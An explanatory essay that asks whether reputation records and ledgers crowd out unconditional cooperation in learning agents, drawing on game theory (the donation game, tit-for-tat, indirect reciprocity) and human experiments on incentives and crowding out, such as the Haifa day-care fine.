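# Does perfect bookkeeping of obligations crowd out unconditional cooperation in learned agents?

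## Social dilemmas, records of past conduct and agents that learn

In computer science, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Suppose one such agent cleans data for other agents on a shared platform. Agents gain a point when they help and lose one when they refuse, and anyone can look up an agent's total. An agent that joined this morning asks for help. Nobody has dealt with it yet, so it has no record for the helper to look up. Cleaning its data would take a little computing time, which is worth much less to the helper than the clean data is to the newcomer.

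Systems of roughly this kind exist. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives agents public identities and lets their clients post feedback about them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains by mid-May. Blank records are normal in such systems. Under the rating method in *Anduin* (2026), a design for marketplaces of agents, a newly listed provider stays unrated until at least one buyer has tried it.

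Designers build these records because they can give agents an incentive to cooperate. But an agent that consults a record before every decision may help only when the record gives it a reason to. It would then not be cooperating unconditionally, which means helping at the same rate whatever the record shows, and also when there is no record. Economists call it crowding out when an incentive weakens a motive to help that existed without it. Whether anything similar happens in agents that learn depends on how records change the incentives and on how these agents learn their behavior.

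### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The newcomer's request is a small part of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells can each stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other one does, but both are worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. The mathematician Albert Tucker made up the prison story to explain an existing game to psychologists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher, who devised the game, had already persuaded a couple of colleagues in early 1950 to play it a hundred times in a row.

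Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects (refuses to cooperate) while the other cooperates receives T (temptation). Two cooperators each receive R (reward), two defectors each receive P (punishment), and a lone cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many authors also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents built on language models, sets T, R, P and S to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

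The donation game is a simpler relative. One player, the donor, may pay a cost c to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Theorists of reputation favour it because, as *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains, it isolates the question of how an onlooker should revise a donor's reputation after seeing a single act. When both players are donor and recipient at once, the donation game is itself a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 1 and b = 3, a player's payoffs are these:

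| | The partner helps | The partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The player helps** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **The player refuses** | 3 | 0 |

In a single round, a player does better by refusing, whatever the partner does. The player gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping if the partner helps, and 0 by refusing and −1 by helping if the partner refuses. In both columns, refusing saves exactly the cost c. But if both refuse, each gets 0, whereas each would get 2 if both helped.

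The donation game is a special case because defecting saves a player the same amount whether or not the partner defects. In business partnerships or in the defence of a group against a predator, the gain from shirking usually depends on whether the others shirk too. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, call the donation game a "knife-edge case" for this reason, and some of their results about what records can achieve depend on whether a player gains more by defecting against a defector or against a cooperator. Most of the theory of reputation is nevertheless based on the donation game.

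The same payoffs put helpers at a disadvantage when strategies compete. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) considers a population in which everyone meets everyone else equally often and the more successful strategies spread. Defectors always earn more than cooperators, so cooperators dwindle until none are left, and the average payoff falls to its lowest level. Helping can survive only if some other mechanism is added to the game.

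### What another round changes

One addition is a chance, w, that the same two players will meet for another round after this one. Suppose each player follows grim trigger, a strategy of helping until the partner refuses once and then refusing forever.

Two players who keep helping earn b − c in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so each can expect (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A player who refuses in the first round collects b, because the partner is still helping, and then nothing, because the partner never helps again. Helping is at least as good as refusing when

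(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b,

which rearranges to w ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is one third. At w = 1/2 a player can expect 4 from continued help and 3 from refusal. At w = 1/4 the figures are about 2.67 and 3, and the threat is too weak. At one third exactly, both come to 3. Waiting for a later round to refuse does not help the player either, because the chance of yet another round is always w and the choice therefore looks the same each time.

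A threat works only if the player who makes it would carry it out. Here the player would, because refusal is the best reply to a partner who will refuse from now on. Helping that partner only loses the player 1 a round. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) sets out this check in full, with the payoffs on a different scale. Its condition gives the same c/b when rescaled to the donation game.

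The threshold is low, since the average game at w = 1/3 lasts a round and a half. Reaching it makes cooperation possible but not guaranteed, because two players who always refuse are also doing the best they can against each other, however likely another round is. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many laboratory experiments and found that people were more likely to cooperate where the theory allows cooperation to last.

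Grim trigger also needs a record, if only a tiny one. Each player has to know whether the partner has ever refused.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Grim trigger is a case of direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped me. The most famous form of direct reciprocity is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Direct reciprocity suits long relationships, and *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) gives the example of a buyer and a supplier who expect to trade for years. It gives two agents that will meet only once no reason to cooperate.

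In indirect reciprocity, I help you because you helped others. A seller on an online marketplace treats a one-time buyer well because the next buyer will read the ratings. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency. A strategy for indirect reciprocity combines an action rule, which determines whom to help based on their reputation, with an assessment rule, which determines how an onlooker should update someone's reputation after watching them help or refuse.

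Nowak replaces the chance of another round with q, the chance of knowing the other player's reputation. Cooperators in his model help everyone except those they know to be defectors. A defector among them gets help only when its reputation is unknown, so its expected payoff is b(1 − q). A cooperator among cooperators gets b − c. Cooperators do better than the defector when b − c is larger than b(1 − q), that is, when q is larger than c/b. In the running example, a player's reputation must be known more than one time in three.

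In this model, a cooperator cleans the newcomer's data in the opening case because it does not know the newcomer to be a defector. Newcomers are treated just as well in the model of Clark and colleagues, where a player's record is a count of recorded refusals and everyone starts at zero, the best possible record. In both models, the theorists assume this good treatment. The threshold c/b does not require an agent to treat a blank record as a good one.

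A helper has reason to treat a blank record as a bad one. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model a market in which an agent can build a good reputation, cheat once on a large scale, drop the identity and come back under another. They describe reputation by two numbers, its level (how good the evaluations are) and its maturity (how much evidence supports them), and assume that more of either attracts business. If agents can easily get a new identity and quickly build a new reputation, the threat of losing the old one does little to deter cheating. A helper then cannot tell whether a blank record belongs to an honest beginner or to a cheat who has come back.

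### Agents that learn

The players in these models have fixed strategies, which evolution or rational calculation selects. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training. Two kinds of learned agent are relevant here.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its actions from its observations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes total reward as the agent's sole objective. Training adjusts the policy towards actions that brought more reward in the long run. If a trained agent helps those who help it, it does so because that behaviour earned more reward during training, not because a programmer wrote the rule into it.

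When such an agent plays the donation game with a new partner each time and no record, it cannot tell partners apart, so its policy can learn only one overall rate of helping. Each favour reduces its payoff by 1 and does not affect how later partners behave, so training pushes that rate towards zero. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work on multi-agent learning in which independent learners in one-off dilemmas did drift to refusal. If the agent also observes its partner's score, it can learn to help partners with high scores and refuse those with low ones. If others treat the agent according to its own score, helping now can increase its later reward. How it treats partners with blank records depends on what happened after it helped such partners in training.

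A language-model agent, by contrast, is built on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which fixes its general tendencies. The network ordinarily doesn't change during use, but the text it receives does. This text includes a prompt that sets out the situation and the goal, along with any history of earlier events that the system supplies, and the model responds by writing out a decision. A past round can affect the next choice only if it is still in that text or in a store from which the system can fetch it.

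Three things can therefore change how such an agent treats a newcomer, and experimenters can vary each separately. They can prompt the model to act as a generous person, train it further towards moral choices, or change the history it sees. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told their agents the probability of another round, for example 99 per cent, and varied the number of past rounds in view from none to 80. In a separate test, they gave one model extra training on examples of forward-looking reasoning. Both the visible history and the extra training changed how often the agents cooperated.

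### Three kinds of record and the idea of perfect bookkeeping

A record is any stored information about past conduct that an agent can use to decide whether to help. Records take quite different forms, and three recur in the research.

Memory is an agent's own record of past rounds, and its size is the number of rounds the agent can see. Reputation is a record of a partner's conduct towards others, and can be a score, a label such as "good" or "bad", a full history, or gossip. A ledger is a running balance of help given and received, with or without a duty to repay. If A has helped B five times and B has helped A three times, A's memory contains the eight favours in order, a third agent can learn from B's reputation how B has behaved towards A, and the ledger shows B two favours behind.

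Bookkeeping is perfect when the record is complete, accurate, permanent and visible to everyone who must decide. Each condition is harder to meet than it seems. Completeness is difficult because an onlooker can judge whether a refusal was fair only by knowing whether the partner deserved help, which depends on how that partner had treated its own partners. Clark and colleagues point out that this regress has no end, and that few societies could supply the information. Accuracy matters most where the penalty is harsh. In their model, an act of help is recorded as a refusal with a small probability. If that probability is 2 per cent, an agent that always helps has an even chance of at least one false entry after about 34 rounds, and under grim trigger one entry ends cooperation permanently. Their own strategies therefore tolerate a set number of recorded refusals. Nowak describes another remedy,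 generous tit-for-tat, which still helps after a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, or two times in three when b = 3 and c = 1.

Other agents usually cannot see what an agent remembers, so when one agent refuses another, the offender's next partner does not know about it. Memory is also often short-lived. The longest window that Liu and colleagues tried held 80 rounds, in games that could run to 500. Within the window, a software agent's memory can be word-perfect.

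Reputation usually fails the accuracy condition because it depends on what other parties report. ERC-8004 comes close to meeting two of the four conditions, since its feedback is public and the system deletes nothing. A client who withdraws a comment only adds a flag to it. But Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake identities in 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, and put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at under six US cents. Reputations can also be incomplete by choice, as in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), where players decide which signals about their past to disclose. And a permanent entry loses its effect if the agent can abandon the name attached to it, a problem Gatta and colleagues study.

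A ledger can be exact, lasting and open to everyone, but it usually leaves out most of what happened, because a balance records only amounts, not circumstances. It also omits refusals, since nothing changes hands. An agent that has refused all hundred requests made to it and has never received help has a balance of zero, the same as an agent that has just joined.

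## What counts as unconditional cooperation

An unconditional cooperator would help an agent that has refused a hundred requests as often as one that joined this morning, whereas most helpers would treat the two differently if they could tell them apart. Unconditional cooperation is therefore a property of an agent's policy. Four probabilities describe the relevant part of that policy: those of helping a partner whose record is good, bad, blank or hidden. A blank record is one the agent can open but finds empty, and a hidden record is one it cannot open, perhaps because the system keeps none.

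An unconditional cooperator has four equal, high numbers. They have to be high because an agent that never helps anyone also has four equal numbers. No theory fixes how high is high enough, so it is usually more informative to report the numbers than to sort agents into two classes. Here are three agents with invented numbers:

| Chance of helping when the partner's record is | Good | Bad | Blank | Hidden |
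|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat helper** | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Strict reciprocator** | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Generous reciprocator** | 95% | 65% | 95% | 95% |

In a population where every partner has a good record, the flat helper, the strict reciprocator and the generous reciprocator all help 95 per cent of the time, so observing their behaviour cannot distinguish them. If 80 per cent of partners have good records, 10 per cent bad ones and 10 per cent blank ones, the flat helper still helps 95 per cent of the time, while the strict reciprocator drops to 76 per cent and the generous reciprocator to 92. The generous reciprocator helps partners with blank records as often as the flat helper does, so only its treatment of partners with bad records distinguishes the two.

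Overall cooperation rates can mislead in real experiments too. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports on language models that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on the same networks as people in an earlier experiment. Cooperation by one model, Llama 4, fell early and then levelled off, roughly as it had among people. But the model responded differently to its neighbours. On one network, after the model had defected, its chance of cooperating moved in the opposite direction from people's as more of its neighbours cooperated.

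To compare the four cases fairly, an experimenter has to keep everything except the record the same, including what an agent gives up by helping and the instructions it receives. A language-model agent prompted to help everyone may well help 95 per cent of the time in all four cases. That would make it an unconditional cooperator under that prompt, but a new prompt to help only partners in good standing could immediately turn it into a strict reciprocator. Developers generally train these models to be helpful assistants, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues point out, so some willingness to help may remain without any such instruction. An experimenter could measure that willingness by running the four cases under a neutral prompt.

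### Generous tit-for-tat

When b = 3 and c = 1, generous tit-for-tat forgives a refusal two thirds of the time, which is close to the generous reciprocator's 65 per cent. Forgiving more often makes it easier to recover from mistakes, but if a strategy forgives too often, a selfish partner does better by refusing than by helping.

Consider a player whose partner follows generous tit-for-tat. Refusing now saves the player c. The partner's next move depends only on the player's current one, so the player pays for the refusal only in the next round, when the partner helps with probability g instead of 1. The expected loss is b(1 − g). If another round is practically certain, refusing does not pay as long as

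b(1 − g) ≥ c,

which rearranges to g ≤ 1 − c/b. The most forgiving safe rate is therefore 1 − c/b. If another round comes only with probability w, the expected loss falls to wb(1 − g) and the limit to 1 − c/(wb), which is about 63 per cent at w = 0.9 with the same b and c.

If one of two ordinary tit-for-tat players mistakenly refuses to cooperate, the two take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. With a forgiveness rate of two thirds, each refusal provokes another only one time in three, so a mistake leads on average to half a further refusal.

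Generous tit-for-tat is still conditional cooperation, because it sometimes refuses a partner who has just refused, and this gives a selfish partner its reason to help. But it may refuse very rarely. If the benefit of help is a hundred times the cost, as it might be when a little computing time saves a newcomer hours of work, generous tit-for-tat helps 99 times in 100 after a partner refuses. An experimenter would need about 300 such trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it refuse even once.

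### Types of human cooperator

Economists can elicit something close to a policy from people. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a public goods game, a social dilemma for a group. Each of four people received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so for each token contributed, the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the other three gained 1.2 in total. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

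Participants filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution of the other three group members, from 0 to 20. They also made one ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. In each group, the table counted for one randomly chosen person, and the ordinary contributions counted for the rest. Because everyone played only once, nobody could gain a reputation by filling in the table generously.

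Of the 44 students, 22 gave more when the others gave more, though most tended to give somewhat less than the others did. Thirteen gave nothing at any level. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered them. Only one student gave the same positive amount whatever the others did, a small unconditional contribution of one token.

Later studies had similar results. *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) classified 55 per cent of people as conditional cooperators and 23 per cent as free riders, who never contribute. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications and found that unconditional cooperation above a minimal level was "very rare".

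Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, had 232 people in the United States play both the public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player chose one reply to cooperation and one to defection. The table compares their results with those of the original Zurich study.

| Type | Public goods game, Zurich | Public goods game, United States | Prisoner's dilemma, United States |
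|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | 50% | 79% | 58% |
| **Never cooperates** | 30% | 14% | 34% |
| **Same positive contribution or cooperation regardless** | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| **Other** | 18% | 4% | 4% |

Only two of the 232 people cooperated unconditionally in both games. Eight of the eleven people who always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma were conditional cooperators in the public goods game, as were 44 of the 78 who never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Eichenseer and Moser suggest that some people did not fully understand the public goods game and only looked like conditional cooperators, in which case the 79 per cent is too high.

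If so few people help at the same rate whatever others do, a record can displace little strictly unconditional cooperation in people. It could still displace the help people give when they know nothing about their partners. The ordinary contributions in the Zurich study are the nearest equivalent to the blank and hidden cases. Fischbacher and colleagues call them "unconditional contributions", meaning only that participants made them without information about the others. Conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average, and free riders gave 2.0. These contributions are not necessarily generous, since a selfish player might contribute in the hope that the person whose table counts will match the amount.

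### Giving by need

An agent can ignore records and still help some partners more than others. It might clean data for partners with urgent deadlines and turn away those who can wait. This is need-based giving, in which help depends on the recipient's need and creates no debt, as in some customs among Maasai herders. Such an agent passes the four-part test if the experimenter compares equally needy partners. Otherwise the result can be misleading, because partners with bad records may get less help elsewhere and so need more. The agent would then help them more often than partners with good records, even though it never looked at a record.

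The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills drew a related distinction between exchange relationships, in which people give benefits and expect repayment, and communal relationships, in which they give according to the other person's needs without expecting anything specific in return. *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) describes an experiment on record keeping that Clark published in 1984. Pairs of friends or strangers worked on a joint task for a reward that they could split equally or by contribution. Strangers typically used pens of different colours, which kept track of who had done what, while friends generally chose not to.

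Clark, Mills and Corcoran (1989) found that whether people pay more attention to a friend or a stranger depends on what they are watching for. They counted how often participants looked at a set of lights. For some participants, a change in the lights would mean that the other person needed help. For others, it would mean that the other person had made a substantial contribution to a joint task. Participants looked more often for signs of need when the other person was a friend, and more often for signs of a contribution when the other person was a stranger. The lights never changed, and participants could not have provided the help anyway, so the experiment is evidence about what people keep track of, but only indirect evidence about whom they help.

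The psychologist Daniel Batson objected that communal and exchange relationships differ less than they seem to. People may avoid counting favours because they want to be liked, and the difference may be little more than etiquette. Clark and Mills (1993), in *The Difference between Communal and Exchange Relationships*, replied that wanting to be liked could not explain all the findings, and that their distinction explained why the etiquette differed. They also argued that people can follow communal norms for selfish reasons without undermining the distinction. This seems right if the distinction concerns rules of giving, but it means that the experiments cannot establish that friends are altruists.

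Friendship can be conditional even when friends keep no tally of favours, because they may still pay close attention to loyalty. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that people choose friends partly as allies for future conflicts. In their first study, 54 students ranked their ten best friends and estimated where each friend would rank them. The odds that a student ranked a friend higher were about five times as great for each one-standard-deviation rise in that estimate.

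### Helping without looking at the cost

People tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with the envelope game. In each round, the first player receives an envelope stating the temptation to defect, which is usually low but occasionally high. The player chooses whether to open it, then whether to cooperate or defect. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

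Suppose that cooperating earns the first player 1 per round, while defecting earns 2 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. If the second player stays, another round follows with probability 0.8, so lasting cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to the first player. If the second player leaves only after a defection, a first player who looks in the envelope and finds 10 will defect, because 10 is more than 5. If the second player also leaves whenever the first player looks, a first player who looks has no future rounds to lose and might as well defect, which earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 on average. This is less than 5, so the first player does better by leaving the envelope shut and cooperating.

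In general, cooperation without looking can last when the average temptation to defect is no larger than the value of the relationship, while cooperation with looking can last only when the highest temptation is no larger than that value. The second player has reason to care whether the first player looks if an occasional defection does so much harm that a partner who cooperates only at low temptation is worse than no partner. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, and cooperation without looking emerged from many random starting points. Populations could also settle on constant defection, which is an equilibrium at any temptation.

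On this account, friends do not track favours because their help depends on the friendship's long-term value, which a single recent favour barely changes. But the first player in the game ignores only the cost of helping. The second player can continue or leave and never acquires a bad record, so the game does not determine how the first player would treat a partner with a bad record. Someone might agree to proofread a paper without asking how long it is, and still refuse anyone who had once declined to return the favour.

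The experimental support is mixed. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) measured calculation by whether participants chose to see the exact cost of cooperating and, in a second experiment, by how long they considered it. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided, and those who did so both seemed and were more trustworthy. However, FORRT's replication record lists one attempt to replicate the paper, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, as failed. *Two LEVYNA Team Members Receive Prestigious Awards*, from the Czech research group LEVYNA, describes three further studies with more than 2,200 participants. Costly signals of commitment chosen under time pressure did not consistently predict later cooperation, while cheap signals chosen with more time to think were more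 reliable. Helping without calculation may earn trust in some settings, but these results do not support a general rule that quick helpers are more dependable.

Checking a partner's record may also harm the relationship. In *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions* (Ma, Sanfey and Ma, 2020), 37 people decided whether to invest €6 in a partner who could share the proceeds or keep them. Before deciding, they could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether the partner had repaid an earlier investor. When turning tiles was free, participants turned fewer if they thought the partner would find out how many. The most common belief was that more checking would make the partner less likely to repay. The partners were simulated, so this is evidence of what investors expected, not of how real partners react. Investors still invested more often when the tiles they turned showed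 a better record, so their reluctance to be seen checking did not amount to unconditional trust.

### Help given to earn trust

Whether an agent cooperates unconditionally depends on its policy, not on why it acquired that policy. An agent that helps 95 per cent of the time, whether a partner's record is good, bad, blank or hidden, cooperates unconditionally even if training rewarded it for being trusted. The same applies to people who help without calculating because it makes others trust them, although their help may look conditional.

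The motive can still make a difference when nobody is watching. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (2014) distinguishes generosity out of concern for others from strategic generosity, which someone might use to win a partner's trust and then exploit it. The paper cites evidence that people are more generous when they know a new partner will hear about it. In the model of *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026), people contribute to a group effort so that observers will trust them later. Their decision to contribute doesn't depend on the benefit to the group, so they may contribute even when it helps nobody.

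An agent with this motive might help every kind of partner when its acts go on its record, and refuse all of them when its acts are not recorded. Its four numbers would be equal in both situations but high only in the first, so its help would be conditional even though it treated all partners alike. An experimenter can detect this by running the four cases twice, once with the helper's act added to its record and once without.

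Some agents that learned to help because it benefited them might still pass both times. In a variant of the envelope game, opening the envelope also reveals how likely another round is. A player who has learned not to look does not know when another round is unlikely, so it helps even a partner it will never meet again. Hoffman and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why people cooperate in one-off laboratory games. The player has the habit because helping usually benefits it, but it does not check whether helping will do so this time.

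## Crowding out in people: the evidence for and against

Suppose that 60 people in 100 would help a stranger load a sofa into a van for nothing. A small payment would attract another 20, who care only about the money. If the two motives added up, 80 people would help. But the offer puts off 30 of the original 60, so only 50 help, fewer than the 60 who would have helped for nothing.

The crowding out in this example is the loss of 30, not the overall drop of 10. If the offer had put off only 10 people, 70 would have helped and the payment would have looked like a success, even though it reduced goodwill. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call the assumption that motives add up "separability". They define crowding out as occurring whenever an incentive's total effect is smaller than its effect through costs and benefits alone. Crowding out is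 strong when the incentive reduces help overall. Crowding in occurs when the offer increases goodwill, so that more than 80 people help.

An experimenter who finds that a payment increased help therefore cannot conclude that it crowded nothing out. That conclusion requires a third figure, the 80 in the example, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that many experiments do not provide it. A record displaces help only if someone helps less in some situation than they would have without the record, so a disappointing incentive is not enough to show displacement. The ten people who walk away in the second version of the example would meet this condition, even though total help increased.

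### The presence of an incentive and its size

Some people react to the fact that there is a price at all, others to how high it is. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes put both reactions into one formula. In simpler symbols than theirs, a person who faces an incentive contributes

r + s + G(1 + p + m·s)

to a shared project. Here r is the person's own return from contributing, s is the incentive per unit, and G is the goodwill they would have without any incentive. The effect of an incentive's mere presence is p, and m is the effect of each unit of it. Under separability both are zero, and under crowding out at least one is negative.

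If r = 5 and G = 10, the person contributes 15 without an incentive. If p = −0.3 and m = 0, any incentive destroys 3 units of goodwill, so an incentive of 2 lowers the contribution to 14, and only an incentive above 3 raises it above 15. If instead p = 0 and m = −0.05, each unit of incentive destroys half a unit of goodwill, and an incentive of 4 raises the contribution to 17 rather than 19. Both effects are proportional to G, so the people who would have given most freely lose the most goodwill.

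Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate both effects from an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala with 192 German students. Without a bonus, selfish students would have contributed 25 units each, but the actual average was 37. A small bonus for the highest contributor barely changed the average. A large one raised it to 53, close to the 50 that selfish students would have given. By their estimates, each unit of bonus had about a quarter less effect than separability implies, and the mere presence of a bonus eliminated about a fifth of what students had been giving beyond their own interest. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from extending a straight line through two averages back to a bonus of almost nothing, and contributions under the small bonus did not differ significantly from those under none.

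The sofa example also comes from a real study, in which Heyman and Ariely asked people how willing they would be to help load a sofa. A small payment made them much less willing than no payment, while a moderate payment made them more willing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of a payment, regardless of its size, reduced willingness by 27 per cent.

The mere presence of a fine can also make people more cooperative. Cardenas had Colombian villagers play a game about a shared resource, similar to the ones they lived from. Without a fine, they took 44 per cent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 per cent less than selfish players would have under the same fine. A higher fine made almost no further difference. Cardenas concluded that the fine worked mainly by alerting people to what they had in common, and hardly at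 all as a deterrent.

### Distrust, control and changed norms

People draw conclusions from someone's choice to use an incentive. A generous reward suggests that the task is unpleasant, and the threat of a fine suggests that the person making it expects cheating. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, an investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenter tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to send back. The investor also named a desired return, and some investors could threaten to fine a trustee who sent less. For a given investment, trustees returned less when the investor threatened a fine, and more when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. Only a third of the investors who had the option did not use it, and they earned 50 per cent more than those who did. The investors who turned over fewer tiles when they thought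 their partner would find out seem to have expected a similar reaction to checking.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied a milder measure, a minimum that a principal (the person who benefits from the work) could set before the agent chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly saw it as a sign of distrust. The minimum also forced more work from agents who would otherwise have done very little, so its net effect on the principal's earnings was not simply negative. Later experiments reproduced this hidden cost, but it disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. That may matter for reputation systems, because a system that scores everybody is more like the two-sided minimum than like one person deciding to check up on another.

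Control may discourage cooperation even when nobody has shown distrust. Warneken and Tomasello found that children under two eagerly fetched objects that an adult could not reach. After the experimenters rewarded them with a toy, the children helped 40 per cent less often. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes attribute this to a loss of autonomy, because a reward gives children no obvious reason to think badly of the person who gives it. The children may also have come to expect a toy.

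An incentive can also change people's idea of what kind of situation they are in. Someone who would do a neighbour a favour for free may see it as a sale if they are paid, and feel free to consider only their own interest. About half of the 50 experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fit this explanation, more than fit any other. Many experiments fit several explanations, however, so Bowles and Polanía-Reyes had to judge which one explained the result best.

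### What a rewarded good deed reveals

Part of the reason to do good is that others think well of those who do. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built a model in which rewards interfere with this. A person chooses a contribution, a, to get as much as possible of

(vₐ + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + x·[γₐ·E(vₐ | a, y) − γ_y·E(v_y | a, y)].

The terms before x are the direct benefit. Here vₐ is how much the person values contributing for its own sake, y is the reward per unit contributed, v_y is how much the person values money, and C(a) is the cost of contributing. The remaining terms describe reputation. Onlookers see the contribution and know the reward, and from these they estimate the person's public spirit, E(vₐ | a, y), and greed, E(v_y | a, y). The person wants to seem public-spirited and not greedy, and the weights γₐ and γ_y measure how much they care about each. The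 factor x is visibility, which covers the chance that anyone notices the act, how many people hear about it and how long a record of it lasts. The onlookers may include the person's later self, who remembers what they did better than why they did it.

With no reward, a large contribution is good evidence of public spirit. With a reward, it could equally be evidence of a liking for money. If the two traits vary independently and to the same extent, and follow a normal distribution, the weight that onlookers put on a contribution as a sign of public spirit is

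1/(1 + y²).

The weight is 1 without a reward, one half at y = 1 and one fifth at y = 2. A person who gives partly for admiration gets more money and less admiration as the reward rises. If enough people care enough about admiration, raising the reward lowers total contributions over some range.

On this account, a reward should do most harm when others can see it. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (Graf, Merz and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people worked to raise money for charity. Pay made them work harder when nobody else could see that they were paid. When others could see, they worked only as hard as unpaid people, or less hard.

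Bénabou and Tirole find further support in a trial by Mellström and Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Some were offered no payment, some could earn about $7, and some could either keep the $7 or give it to a cancer charity. The table shows the share of each group that agreed to join.

| | No payment | Payment | Payment or gift to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 52% | 30% | 53% |
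| **Men** | 28% | 37% | 33% |

The payment had no statistically significant effect on men. The share of women fell by 22 percentage points and recovered fully when they could give the money away. Bénabou and Tirole can explain this if women have more reason than men to want to appear caring. But the trial did not measure that wish, and its evidence for crowding out comes only from the women, one half of a fairly small sample.

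In this model, a reward crowds out the hope of a good reputation, but the person's own concern for others, vₐ, stays the same. If the sponsor withdraws the reward and nobody remembers it, people should help as much as they did before.

### Fines and bonuses in the field

The most famous case of crowding out took place at ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents collected their children late each week. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than three dollars, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. After another twelve weeks they withdrew it without explanation. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

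| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with a fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without one** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and did not come down again. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the wait into a service they could buy.

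Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not require parents to have had any goodwill to lose. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. Parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would follow. They tested this over several weeks, found that it was true, and still had no reason to fear a harsher penalty once the fine was removed. This would explain why lateness rose slowly and did not fall back afterwards.

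Staff commonly wrote down the names of late parents even before the study, and lateness rose only when the centres introduced a fine. This is weak evidence that records are harmless, since the parents may not have known or cared about the list, but the rise after the fine is not evidence that records do harm.

Other researchers later described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and randomly varied the penalty. Respondents said they would be late less often under a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when it ended. The researchers found very little sign that the fine had crowded out social motives. The respondents had no real teacher waiting for them, so the survey does not overturn the Haifa result, but it does make that result harder to generalise.

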